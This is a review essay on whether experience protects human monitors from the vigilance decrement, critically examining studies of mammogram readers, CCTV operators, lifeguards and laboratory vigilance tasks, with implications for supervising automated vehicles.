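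The readers called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.99% by the 40th case and 3.24% by the 200th. They also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. There was no reliable change in the share of women in whom they detected cancer, even though 200 cases took most readers more than two hours. Their sensitivity (d′) was stable, but they required stronger evidence before calling a woman back.

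Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this as an improvement in accuracy, because readers recalled fewer healthy women. That is a real benefit, since in a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 women. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed cancers here, because only about 1% of the women had cancer, and a reader who recalled nobody would have been right about 99% of the time.

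Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) studied nearly three million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway over seven years. In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, they report that cancer detections did fall slightly.

| | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 360 | 148 |
| Women | 1,069,566 | 610,104 |
| Shortest gap that counted as a break | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Recalls (England) or false positives (Norway) | 4.66% at the start, 3.24% at the 200th case | 5.4% at the 10th case, 3.9% at the 200th |
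| Cancers detected | No reliable change | 4.0 per 1,000 at the 10th case, 3.6 at the 200th |
| Time per case | Mean of 74 seconds at the start, 55 at the 200th case | Median of 35 seconds at the 10th case, 23 at the 150th |

The English data do not rule out a fall in cancer detection as large as the 10% fall in the Norwegian rate, although the two results seem to disagree. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this gives a best estimate of about an 8% fall in the odds (0.998^40 ≈ 0.92), with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

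The two estimates are so close that they may not really differ. If they do, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer a possible explanation. English readers may recall many women with only minimal signs of cancer, so a somewhat stricter criterion would mostly spare healthy women from recall, whereas in Norway it might lead readers to miss more cancers.

Neither country's data show much loss of sensitivity in the signal detection sense. Backmann and colleagues estimate that radiologists flagged 88.6% of cancers at the 10th case and 84.8% at the 200th, while correctly clearing 94.8% and then 96.2% of healthy women. These rates give a d′ of 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.80 at the 200th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.37. Almost all of the change is what one would expect if the radiologists had only become more reluctant to flag a case. They still missed more cancers, and the consequences for patients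 are the same whatever the reason.

The Norwegian decline might be partly an artefact of reading order. Radiologists found cancer in 7.2 per 1,000 of the first three cases in a session but in only 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases out of their main analysis because they think coworkers sometimes pointed out suspicious mammograms, which radiologists then read first. But if some flagged cases came fourth or fifth, the cancers left for later in the session would have been fewer and perhaps harder to see.

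The study also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it left out cancers that both missed. The real share of cancers detected must therefore have been lower than these figures suggest. The English researchers did include cancers that were found through symptoms in the next three years. They could also check whether the order of cases caused the changes, because in half of the trial the two readers went through the same list in opposite directions. Both readers became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on.

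### Why performance might hold steady without expertise

These professionals' performance declined much less than that of volunteers in typical vigilance experiments, at least at moderate workloads. Their working conditions, rather than their training, could account for much of the difference.

Most of these screeners and readers controlled how long they looked at each image. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening images stay in view until the reader moves on. A radiologist whose attention wanders briefly therefore loses only time, as did the NORAD operators, whose tracks stayed on the display. However, the readers in both countries spent less time on each case as a session went on, so they were not generally slowing down to compensate. If self-pacing protected them, it must have done so through pauses and second looks at the occasional difficult case.

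Studies of industrial inspection give some further support to the idea that pacing matters. Ghylin and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which inspectors used electrical currents to look for flaws, setting their own pace and taking breaks when they wanted. Their hits and false alarms did not change significantly between the two halves of a four-hour task. In a 1975 study of people inspecting chicken carcasses on a processing line, detections rose at first and then fell slowly for over an hour, ending below their starting level. Inspectors on a processing line have much less chance to look again, which may help explain the difference, but the jobs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

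Mammogram readers can also decide when to take a break. A reader who feels her concentration slipping may stop after 60 cases, so she isn't counted in the figures for the 150th. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked for differences between people who work long and short sessions by looking only at sessions of a given minimum length. Recalls and reading times still fell. But readers may have worked longer on days when they felt fresh. To find out what happens to readers who have to continue, a study would have to assign session lengths and not let them leave early.

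Years of experience with rare targets did not give English mammogram readers a constant criterion for recalling women. Readers who examined thousands of mammograms a year became stricter in the course of a session. After a break they were readier to recall women again, though a short break had less effect than a night away from work. They already knew that cancer is rare, so they can't have been learning this from scratch. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal mammograms lowers a reader's expectation that the next one will be abnormal.

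None of the field studies included novices. The closest comparison is a 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues describe. Novices screened simulated baggage for an hour, taking breaks of either five or ten minutes every 20 minutes, or whenever they liked. Their performance did not differ across the three schedules. So people do not need professional experience to cope with a flexible schedule on this task, though the experiment does not show how novices would perform without breaks.

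### Rare targets and unfamiliar knives

Trained people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which has little to do with how long they have been watching. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In a later experiment with X-ray images of bags, misses rose from 20% to 46% when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 2%.

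The prevalence effect can make observers miss a large share of targets from early in a session, but the cause of these misses seems much the same as in the long sessions described above. Observers want more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner.

Training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 people who had just completed their training and found that they too missed more threats when threats were rare. The study can't show what years of practice would do, but researchers have found a similar pattern among radiologists.

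Feedback may matter more than expertise. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which experts and novices looked for blast cells, which are immature blood cells. When the cells were rare, both groups adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them if they received feedback on their answers, but neither group shifted reliably without it. Feedback presumably makes people notice how often "nothing there" is the right answer. The shift also depended on feedback in another experiment, in which people looked for road hazards, which are rare for test drivers too.

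Employers can use feedback to shift the criterion the other way. Wolfe's group gave observers a short burst of searches in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right. The observers became more willing to report a target and stayed that way when targets became rare again. Threat image projection works partly on this principle, although it adds fictional threats to only 1% to 4% of bags, so targets are still rare.

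Practice makes people better at finding the things they have practised on. In a 2004 experiment by McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 16 young volunteers learned to find knives in X-ray images of luggage. They improved, but the improvement did not carry over when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. Kramer, quoted in Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, said that the benefits of training were mostly specific to the items people had trained on. The volunteers weren't professional screeners, who see a much wider range of items during training and at work. The result is still a reason to keep adding new threats to a training programme, but it doesn't indicate that practice on knives would help anyone concentrate for longer.

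## When experienced and inexperienced observers keep the same watch, who declines?

The airport and hospital studies followed only professionals, so the strongest available test of whether expertise slows the decline is to have novices and professionals watch the same display for the same length of time. If only the novices' detections fall, the difference can't be due to the task.

Few researchers have compared experienced and inexperienced observers on the same watch. *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a scoping review, found only twelve empirical studies of vigilance at work, and they relied heavily on laboratory simulations. According to the review's summary, expertise made a significant difference to outcomes, but that could equally mean that experts started at a higher level or that they declined more slowly.

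A reliable decline among novices but not among experts does not show that the two groups declined at different rates, because the experts may have declined by nearly as much. Researchers have to compare the two changes directly, and the difference between them is noisier than either change alone.

### Camera operators and students

Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested 42 full-time camera operators and 31 students who had never done the job. The data came from Fiona Donald's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* (2011), which gives the results in more detail. Everyone watched the same 90-minute video of people at work in heavy industry and had to report four kinds of suspicious movement, such as a flick of a broom. The video contained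 18 of these movements, one every five minutes on average. About two-thirds of the participants also saw shapes or pictures that Donald had added to the video to keep them alert. These made no reliable difference to detection, so she pooled the groups.

At first the 42 operators seemed not to decline. Donald then looked for possible reasons they varied so much, and learned that their six employers used cameras in two ways. At three of them, operators mostly responded to alarms, and the events they looked for tended to be large movements, such as someone crawling under a fence. Donald called these 13 operators generalists. At the other three, 29 operators searched the pictures themselves for small, quick movements, and she called them specialists. "Specialist" refers to the type of surveillance, and nobody had assessed how good these operators were at their jobs.

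| Average per person | Novices (31) | Generalists (13) | Specialists (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected, first half-hour | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Targets detected, second half-hour | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Targets detected, third half-hour | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Share of all 18 targets detected | 43% | 44% | 60% |
| False alarms, first half-hour | 2.6 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| False alarms, second half-hour | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
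| False alarms, third half-hour | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The three groups performed similarly at first and then diverged. In the 1982 radar experiment, the controllers and students had differed from the start and slowed at about the same rate. Novices and generalists detected reliably fewer targets in the second half-hour than in the first, and did not reliably recover. Specialists held roughly steady for an hour and then improved. Donald also compared the three groups' changes over time directly, and they differed by slightly more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.04).

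Most of the support for a real difference between specialists and novices comes from the last half-hour. From the first half-hour to the second, specialists detected about 0.35 fewer targets and novices about 1 fewer. Going by the thesis's test results, that gap is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could well be chance. From the first half-hour to the last, specialists detected 0.6 more targets and novices 0.6 fewer, a gap of about two and a half times its standard error.

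The late improvement has at least two explanations besides sustained attention. Participants could see the time on their monitors, and Donald suggests that the operators may have made an extra effort as the end approached. A test driver on an open-ended shift might never make that effort. The three half-hours also contained different target movements, and the specialists' clear advantage was on the difficult ones, where they detected an average of 5.0 and the novices 3.0. If the last half-hour contained more of the movements that specialists are good at spotting, their score would have risen without any change in their attention.

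Specialists also raised about twice as many false alarms as novices over the whole video (13.5 against 6.7), and generalists raised three times as many as novices (20.8). When Donald combined detections and false alarms into a single accuracy score, specialists and novices scored almost the same. No group's accuracy changed reliably over the 90 minutes, though the novices' change was close to significant (p = 0.06). The generalists' false alarms halved as their detections fell, which looks like a stricter criterion. The novices' false alarms fell only slightly, so they probably lost sensitivity or stopped looking some of the time. Donald could not calculate d′ in the usual way, because a continuous video has no fixed number of harmless events from which to calculate a false alarm rate.

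She also divided the operators only after her first analysis had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely. She had already excluded some operators, largely for raising too many false alarms. Seventeen of those were generalists, which left only 13 generalists in the table, and these are probably more careful than generalists usually are.

Donald also used body language and long gaps without a response to estimate when people had stopped paying attention. In the first half-hour, 39% of novices and 10% of specialists seemed to lose attention at least once. In the second, the figures were 68% and 48%. These estimates partly depend on the detection scores, because missing several targets in a row also produces a long gap. This overlap makes it unsurprising that Donald and Donald (2015), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, found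 lower detection among people who disengaged. Still, nearly half of the specialists apparently lost concentration during the hour in which their detections held up, so their expertise probably didn't make them immune to lapses in attention.

### Lifeguards and a simulated pool

Sharpe and Smith (2024) compared lifeguards by length of experience in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*. They had 108 working lifeguards watch a simulated pool for 60 minutes on a screen 16 feet wide. Thirty-two computer-controlled bathers moved about at random. Every five minutes, one of them sank over 30 seconds while treading water, and the lifeguards had to press a clicker when they noticed. All the lifeguards saw the same 11 drownings in the same order.

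| | Experienced | Intermediate | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lifeguards | 20 | 47 | 41 |
| Average time in the job | 15 years | 3.5 years | 5 months |
| First significant fall from the first drowning | Seventh drowning (35 minutes) | Second drowning (10 minutes) | None |

The experienced lifeguards' overall detection rate was 27 percentage points higher than the intermediate group's and 44 points higher than the novices'. Much of the gap between the novices and the other two groups was there from the start, since only about 27% of novices detected the first drowning and both other groups did significantly better.

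The novices' detection rate fell from 27% to zero. From the sixth drowning onwards, the 41 novices missed all six remaining drownings, a total of 246 misses. A quick reading of the table's last row suggests that they held up best, because Sharpe and Smith conclude that detection fell over time in the other two groups but not among novices. However, the novices' rate started so low that it could fall by only 27 points, which was too little to be significant in the comparisons between individual drownings. Sharpe and Smith recognise this floor effect.

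The floor also weakens the test of whether the three groups declined differently. The result was highly significant, but one group's performance couldn't fall any further after half an hour, which would have made the curves differ in shape anyway. Comparing the experienced and intermediate groups is more useful because both had room to fall. The experienced lifeguards seem to have started declining 25 minutes later than the intermediate group.

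This delay is uncertain because experienced lifeguards could have been declining for some time before the fall became statistically significant. Even without a correction for multiple comparisons, a standard paired test would give a significant result only if at least four people in a group detected the first drowning but missed a later one, even if nobody changed the other way. Four people are 20% of the experienced group but less than 9% of the intermediate group. Sharpe and Smith did apply a correction, which raises the minimum for both groups.

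Each point on the curve is also based on a single drowning in one part of the pool. If the second drowning happened somewhere hard to see, intermediate lifeguards might have missed it and experienced ones caught it, even if no one's attention had dropped. Varying the order of the drownings between participants would have separated the effect of time from the difficulty of each drowning.

Sharpe and Smith did not record false alarms, because the researcher in the room was too busy noting detections. A lifeguard who clicked at anything doubtful would have detected more drownings, and no one could tell from the data. Experienced lifeguards may therefore have had better sensitivity, a looser criterion or both. A looser criterion is different from staying attentive, though it may be useful in a real pool, where a needless second look takes little effort.

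Eye trackers showed that all three groups of lifeguards looked at fewer places as the hour went on. This drop became significant at 25 minutes in the experienced group and at 10 minutes in the other two. The rest of the gaze results are hard to use. Sharpe and Smith report that experienced lifeguards' gaze rested on each spot for the same length of time throughout, but the statistic they give for this comparison would normally indicate a very large change. They also say that experienced lifeguards' gaze rested on each spot for longer than novices' did, but the average they publish for the experienced group is shorter (2.5 seconds against 3.2).

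Working lifeguards with five months' experience are unlikely to miss every drowning after the first half-hour at a real pool, so the simulation was probably much harder than their job or unlike it in some way. The study still gives good evidence that experienced lifeguards detect more drownings, and some evidence that their decline starts later. But their detections also fell significantly, so the study does not suggest that they could watch indefinitely.

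### Does experience make watching easier, or do good watchers stay?

If the specialists and the experienced lifeguards really did decline less, one possible reason is that familiarity made the watch less effortful. Someone who knows where trouble usually starts can check a few places and ignore the rest. Several of Donald's specialists said they worked this way, looking first for suspicious behaviour and using it to decide whom to watch. One told her, "You keep looking because you think something will happen." No novice or generalist made such comments. If effort depletes attention, as the resource account proposes, these specialists should have had more of it left after an hour.

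In *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this reduction in mental effort. They tested how well 38 controllers of Australian electricity networks used cues, which are learned links between something on the display and an event, such as a pattern of failed circuit breakers that indicates a particular fault. The controllers then did their normal work for two 20-minute periods, one near the start of a shift and one near the end, while a sensor on the forehead measured oxygen levels in a part of the brain that becomes more active during sustained attention. Oxygenation rose about 1% above its resting level in the 14 controllers who used cues well, and about 2.2% in the other 24.

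This fits the idea that skilled monitors spend less effort, but it does not show that they decline more slowly. The difference between the groups did not reliably grow over the 20 minutes, and Sturman and colleagues did not measure whether anyone missed anything. An earlier experiment by Brouwers and colleagues, which they describe, comes closer to showing a slower decline. People watched a simulated railway whose trains followed a hidden pattern, and those who were good at using cues slowed down less over the session.

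However, skill with cues is not the same as experience. The better cue users in the control rooms had worked as controllers for an average of 8.1 years and the others for 9.2, a difference well within chance. In another railway simulation, Sturman and colleagues tested novices on their use of cues in driving. Those who did well showed smaller rises in oxygenation when they watched the trains, and they also performed better. None had experience controlling trains, so a general aptitude for picking up cues may have helped them.

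The other explanation is survivor bias. People who tolerate monitoring stay in the job, and this alone could produce a large difference. Suppose that over an hour, detection rates fall by 10 percentage points for half of 100 new recruits and by 2 points for the other half, an average of 6. Over the next five years, 40 of the fast decliners and 10 of the slow decliners leave. The 50 who remain decline by an average of 3.6 points. A study comparing them with new recruits would find that the veterans declined much less, even though nobody had improved.

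The lifeguard study is especially open to survivor bias. Sharpe and Smith note that lifeguards tend to leave sooner than people in most professions, yet their experienced group had stayed for 15 years on average. People who last that long are unlikely to be typical of those who start the job. This could explain both their higher starting level and their later decline, since managers have good reason to dismiss lifeguards who miss things.

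Among camera operators, the specialists did better than the generalists on most measures in a separate test of visual scanning and attention. Either their work had improved these abilities or their employers had chosen people who already had them. The specialists had also done the job for longer (5.9 years against 2.8), and 28 of the 29 had some training in surveillance skills, compared with 8 of the 13 generalists. All 31 students disliked watching the video, and some called it "torture", while many specialists found it interesting. Perhaps people who hate this work don't stay in it, or skill makes it more absorbing, or the students had little reason to care.

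Across all 42 operators, Donald found that years of camera work did not predict how many targets they detected. Longer-serving operators should detect more if practice makes watching easier or if poor watchers leave the job, so the result fits neither explanation well. It concerns total detections, not the rate of decline, and 42 people are too few to rule out a modest relationship. But it suggests that the kind of work a person has done, or the kind of person an employer recruits, matters more than the number of years.

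### How closely must the experience match?

Generalists had spent an average of nearly three years monitoring surveillance cameras, but they detected no more targets than students did. They were used to waiting for an alarm and then looking for a large movement. The video had no alarms and its targets were small, so it was much closer to the specialists' work. Some specialists coped even though their workplaces were quite different from the one in the video. One said they didn't know that type of environment but had looked at "body language and other cues". The ability to search a live picture for small signs of wrongdoing may therefore carry over between sites, but time spent responding to alarms does not develop that ability.

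Soldiers with some camera experience did no better than civilians in an experiment on noticing unexpected events. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) showed security footage of an alley to 84 infantry personnel and 87 students and university staff, and asked them to describe anything suspicious aloud. A group of people arrived, argued, and appeared to make a drug deal while one of them stole a bicycle. During this, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In the footage shown to half the viewers she left a suspicious parcel, and in the other version she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder.

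Two-thirds of the viewers failed to report her correctly afterwards. This is inattentional blindness, failing to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. The soldiers missed the woman with the parcel 61% of the time and the civilians 50%. For the pirate, the figures were 76% and 81%. Neither difference was reliable, and soldiers with more than ten years' experience did no better than the rest.

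The experiment provides little evidence about the rate of decline, because each person was shown only one unexpected event. It came at the end of a two-minute clip for some viewers and a 43-minute clip for others, and the length made no reliable difference. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that people may have let their attention drift during the long, dull part and recovered it when the group arrived. Because the civilians showed no reliable decline, the experiment could not test whether the soldiers declined less.

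The soldiers also had little experience. They may have monitored cameras for as little as four hours a month, which Näsholm and colleagues convert to an average of about 250 hours over a career, or roughly six full-time weeks. The researchers think this experience didn't help because watching cameras for the army teaches people what to look for in military settings, not how to spot a bicycle thief in an alley.

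Two experiments suggest that experience closer to the task can help people notice the unexpected. In one test, viewers count the passes in a basketball game and often fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Memmert found that people who had played basketball for more than ten years were more likely to see the gorilla than people new to the game. The experienced players knew basketball but had no special practice at monitoring videos. Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a small picture of a gorilla into lung scans that radiologists were searching for nodules. These were exactly the kind of image the radiologists knew best, yet 83% of them missed the gorilla, as did all of the untrained observers. Even experience that closely matched the task gave the radiologists only slight protection against missing something they weren't looking for.

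Sharpe and Smith's lifeguard data could provide another test. Half of the lifeguards worked on beaches and half at pools, but the published analysis divides them only by length of experience. The raw data are public, so someone could check whether the pool lifeguards kept detecting drownings in the simulated pool for longer than beach lifeguards with as many years in the job.

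## Can practice or training remove the decline?

Researchers can test whether practice itself slows the decline by measuring it in the same people before and after training, which avoids the survivor bias in comparisons between veterans and newcomers. Psychologists have tried this with letters, lights and simulated aircraft. Practice often made people better at the task, but their performance usually still declined during each session.

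### When a target always means the same thing

The best theoretical reason to expect protection comes from Schneider and Shiffrin (1977), who proposed that people process information in two ways. Controlled processing takes effort and handles one item at a time, as when someone holds a phone number in mind long enough to dial it. Automatic processing is fast, takes little effort and can handle many items at once, but it develops only with practice. If practice could make a monitor's search automatic, watching would take her very little effort. If the resource account of the vigilance decrement is right, her performance should then decline little.

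Practice can remove the decline only under certain conditions. *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention* (Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, 1982) explains these conditions using search experiments. A participant first learns which characters to look for, then watches a rapid series of frames, each containing a few characters, and reports any target she sees. Under consistent mapping, a target never becomes a character to ignore. If she is looking for digits among letters, for example, a 7 always requires the same response. Under varied mapping, the targets change, so she may have to report a K on one trial and ignore it on the next.

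With varied mapping, a character such as K is a target at one point and something to ignore soon after, so learning to respond to it doesn't help. The participant has to keep comparing what she sees with the current list of targets. With consistent mapping, a character such as 7 is always a target. She responds to it hundreds of times, and eventually it attracts her attention without a deliberate comparison.

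Reaction times support this explanation. In a 1972 experiment by Kristofferson with varied mapping, each extra item on the list slowed people by about 37 milliseconds in the first five days and by 36 milliseconds after nearly a month of practice. When the mapping was consistent, the delay per extra item fell from 28 to 19 milliseconds over 30 days. In another experiment, people looked for words from particular categories, such as animals or furniture, and consistent practice cut the delay per extra category from 92 milliseconds to 2.

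Fisk and Schneider applied the theory to vigilance in 1981 by having people search a continuous series of frames for 50 minutes. With varied mapping, sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.81 on the A′ scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With consistent mapping, the drop was small and not statistically significant. In a later study, a blood alcohol level of 0.1% similarly reduced detection less for consistent targets (2.2%) than for varied ones (9.6%). Both results fit the idea that automatic detection needs little of whatever capacity alcohol or a long watch reduces.

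However, people still missed more of the consistent targets as the session went on. In the vigilance experiments reported in *Automatic/Control Processing Concepts and Their Implications for the Training of Skill* (Schneider, 1982), the hit rate fell by about 15% for consistent targets and about 35% for varied ones. If sensitivity barely changed while hits fell, false alarms must have fallen too, so people had probably adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Automatic detection seems to have preserved their ability to recognise targets better than their readiness to report them.

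People could also do two searches at once, looking for consistent targets in one part of a display and varied targets in another, without losing sensitivity in either. But they had to concentrate on the varied targets to do this, and they became much stricter about reporting the consistent ones.

The vigilance experiment is therefore good evidence that some targets are easier to keep detecting than others, probably because of consistent practice. However, it compared types of target rather than veterans and beginners, and it lasted less than an hour.

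### How much practice, and of what kind?

Schneider's laboratory at first needed about 2,000 trials to make a simple detection task automatic, and later reduced this to fewer than 200. People began to improve after about ten correct detections. Almost any training programme could include this much practice.

But only correct detections helped. People who searched for a letter and did not find it got slightly worse at detecting it. Schneider therefore recommended giving trainees many examples of the critical event and relatively few searches without one. In ordinary monitoring work, most searches contain no critical event. A person who watches for something that happens twice a year will have had only 20 chances to detect it after ten years. Years in the job are therefore a poor measure of the practice that improves detection. This might help explain why Donald found no relationship between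 camera operators' length of service and the number of targets they detected.

Consistent practice can also make people worse at a new task. Shiffrin and Schneider trained people to find letters from the first half of the alphabet among letters from the second half, then swapped the two sets. Hit rates fell below those of beginners, and people needed 2,400 trials to regain the level they had first reached after 900. An experienced monitor who moves to a job where familiar events call for a different response might have the same difficulty.

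### Ten days at the same display

The psychologist Jack Adams tested whether the decline would disappear with repetition. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) describes his research programme for the US Air Force, which used a simulated air defence display 22 inches across. In one experiment, 12 people watched six aircraft symbols for three hours a day on nine consecutive days, and again after a week's rest. About once a minute, the letter G on one of the symbols changed to F. Participants had to lift a hand from a rest button as soon as they noticed a change and then press another button, so Adams's team could time the noticing and the hand movement separately.

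With practice, the hand movements used to respond to a signal got faster over the ten sessions. The time taken to notice a signal did not change reliably from one session to the next, and it still rose within sessions.

Detection did improve among another 12 people who followed the same schedule with a harder display of 36 symbols. At first they took about three times as long to notice a signal, so they had much more room to improve. Their detection times fell until about the seventh session and then levelled off. But on most days they still became slower as the session went on. A supervisor who compared only their daily averages would have seen the improvement but missed this slowing.

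The theory of automatic processing does not easily explain these results. The change from G to F always called for the same response, so the mapping was consistent. At one signal a minute, each person had about 1,800 signals over the ten sessions and would have detected nearly all of them, which is far more practice than Schneider's laboratory eventually needed.

Eye movements may explain the conflict. Schneider's tasks showed a few characters close together, so people could see them all while barely moving their eyes, if at all. A small letter on a large display is hard to read unless one looks almost directly at it. Even if people recognised the F automatically once they looked at it, they still had to keep moving their eyes from symbol to symbol, and they may have done this less as time passed. Adams's other experiments support this explanation. People were slower to notice signals when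 the symbols were further apart, and slower still when they could not predict where the next signal would appear. If this explanation is right, automatic recognition would not protect a driver who had stopped checking the mirrors.

The two research programmes also measured different things. Adams measured reaction times, which can rise even when people can still tell targets from non-targets perfectly well.

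Adams thought the decline was too small to matter in most systems. People noticed almost every signal, and over three hours their detection times usually rose by less than a second and never by more than two. But his signals stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, and even a one-second delay can matter when driving, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in that time.

Adams removed the decline in his experiments by changing the job. When people had to decide whether the changed symbol was in the top or bottom half of the screen and whether its number was odd or even, they no longer slowed down over the session. He found this twice, and Monty confirmed it in 1962. Adams suggested that making decisions kept people alert. The change would presumably help a newcomer as much as a veteran.

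### Feedback in two military laboratories

Telling people how well they are doing is an obvious way to train them, but two US military reports published in 1963 reached different conclusions about whether it works for vigilance.

Adams and Humes tested 45 people on the six-symbol display for three hours a day over four days. On the first two days, after each detection, the experimenters told people in one group how their time compared with their own best average so far. A second group heard only the number of the symbol that had changed, and a third heard nothing. Nobody received feedback on the last two days. The first group was faster on all four days, including the two without feedback. Hearing only the symbol number had no such effect, so the benefit did not come merely from hearing a voice.

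Adams described the improvement from feedback as stable, although two sessions are not much evidence of stability. The feedback made participants faster overall, as experience seems to have done for the air traffic controllers in the 1982 radar experiment, but participants' detection times still rose during each session.

US Army researchers found less benefit. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees with no monitoring experience. The trainees watched a circle of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, at about four a second, and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light.

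In the feedback experiment, 60 trainees watched for an hour. One group saw a green light whenever they detected a signal and a red light whenever they missed one. A second group received this feedback for half of the signals, and a third received none. After a break, everyone watched for another 90 minutes without feedback. The trainees who had received full feedback did best in the first hour, but the difference could have been due to chance, and they had no reliable advantage afterwards. Detections fell over both sessions. Bergum and Lehr concluded that in simple tasks, learning was "a trivial factor at best" in keeping up performance.

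The amount of feedback could account for much of the disagreement. The trainees' hour of feedback included 12 signals, compared with about 360 in Adams's two days. The trainees also had less to learn, because they only had to keep looking at one moving light, while Adams's participants could find better ways of searching six moving symbols. With 20 people in each group, the Army experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

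On the rate of decline, the two reports agree. Neither found that feedback removed it.

Bergum and Lehr had more success with changes to the trainees' working conditions. Ten-minute breaks after each half-hour kept detections almost constant over three half-hour periods. In another experiment, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each trainee about four times in 135 minutes and pointed out any signals he missed. The supervised trainees detected more signals throughout than those left alone, but their performance also declined. Trainees who earned 20 cents for each detection and lost 20 cents for each miss did better than unpaid trainees for the first 20 minutes of an hour's watch, but not after that. In a later session without payment, they did worse than trainees who had never been paid.

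### Elite soldiers and meditators

Some people have had far more training in attention than a few days in a laboratory could provide. Sharpe and Tyndall argued in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that attention declines rapidly "regardless of individual expertise or motivation". Sharpe also led the lifeguard study described earlier. Their article is a commentary with no new data, and it mainly argues that perfect vigilance is impossible. They point out, for instance, that attention rises and falls several times a second, and that the brain networks involved fluctuate even in people with exceptional concentration.

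Even if this argument is right, it doesn't show that expertise gives no protection. If one person's detections fall by 20 points in an hour and another's fall by 5, neither has perfect vigilance, but the second has declined much less. Fluctuations within a second also don't explain why someone would be worse after an hour than after a minute.

The evidence Sharpe and Tyndall cite on soldiers suggests some protection. By their account, Matthews and colleagues showed in 2019 that intensive training enabled US Army Rangers and other elite soldiers to maintain high vigilance for longer than people usually can. Sharpe and Tyndall reply that even elite performers fluctuate and decline when researchers look closely. That is reason to doubt that the soldiers were immune, but it doesn't show that they declined as fast as anyone else. Their companion article, *Designing for human attention*, cites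 the same research for the more modest claim that training cannot maintain high vigilance indefinitely. It also says that experience brings "substantial benefits".

They treat meditation similarly. They cite work by Lutz and colleagues as evidence that experienced Buddhist monks can sustain attention and let their minds wander less for long periods while meditating, but argue that meditation does not remove the basic limits. As they describe it, this evidence also concerns whether some decline remains. They give no rates of decline for the monks, the soldiers, or untrained people doing the same tasks, so a reader cannot tell how much protection the monks or soldiers had.

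Selection could also explain any advantage these groups have, since armies choose elite soldiers carefully and people who dislike sitting still rarely spend years as monks. Focusing on the breath is also a different task from watching for a rare external event.

Sharpe and Tyndall also say that lifeguards decline regardless of experience. If this means everyone declines alike, it fits poorly with Sharpe's study with Smith, in which experienced lifeguards seemed to start declining later than those with intermediate experience.

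### Could road hazards become automatic targets?

Some events on the road have a consistent meaning. Schneider's example is a red traffic light, which drivers stop for without interrupting a conversation. The same light means something different to a pedestrian, but people can learn an automatic response that applies only in one context. An experienced driver has stopped at thousands of red lights, and may well still notice them after a long, dull drive.

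Most hazards look different each time, but practice with some may still help people detect others. In Schneider's experiments, people who practised detecting some of the words in a category also became good at detecting the rest. A driver who has often seen people and animals move into her path may therefore respond quickly the first time a loose horse does.

The greater difficulty is that things that can become hazards are usually harmless. Schneider's participants did not improve at all with practice when a letter was something to ignore twice as often as it was a target. A child on the pavement or a car waiting at a junction is harmless far more often than that. Whether either is a hazard depends on a combination of position, speed and direction. Schneider found that practice made people faster at finding combinations of colour and shape, but their search did not become clearly automatic.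 Hazards also rarely approach from the same angle, and in another of his experiments, where people learned to recognise a sequence of movements, the benefit of consistent practice disappeared when he rotated the sequence.

In 1999, McKenna and Farrand tested whether hazard perception is automatic by giving drivers a second task while they watched for hazards. The second task made experienced drivers worse at detecting hazards, and it affected them more than it affected novices. It should have done them little harm if they detected hazards automatically. The novices may have had less skill to lose, so this result does not prove that experienced drivers put in more effort. But it suggests that experienced drivers' skill depends on effort, in which case it could decline over a long watch.

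Supervising an automated vehicle makes the mapping even less consistent. A driver in control brakes every time someone steps into the road, but a driver who is supervising should nearly always leave the pedals alone because the vehicle brakes by itself. Her target is now a vehicle that is failing to respond to a hazard, which she may not see for weeks. Years of ordinary driving give her no practice at detecting this, and uneventful supervision gives her very little. Takeover training in a simulator could provide many more failures to detect, but the laboratory experiments do not show whether the benefit would last through a long shift on a real road.

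## Do experienced pilots catch automation failures that others miss?

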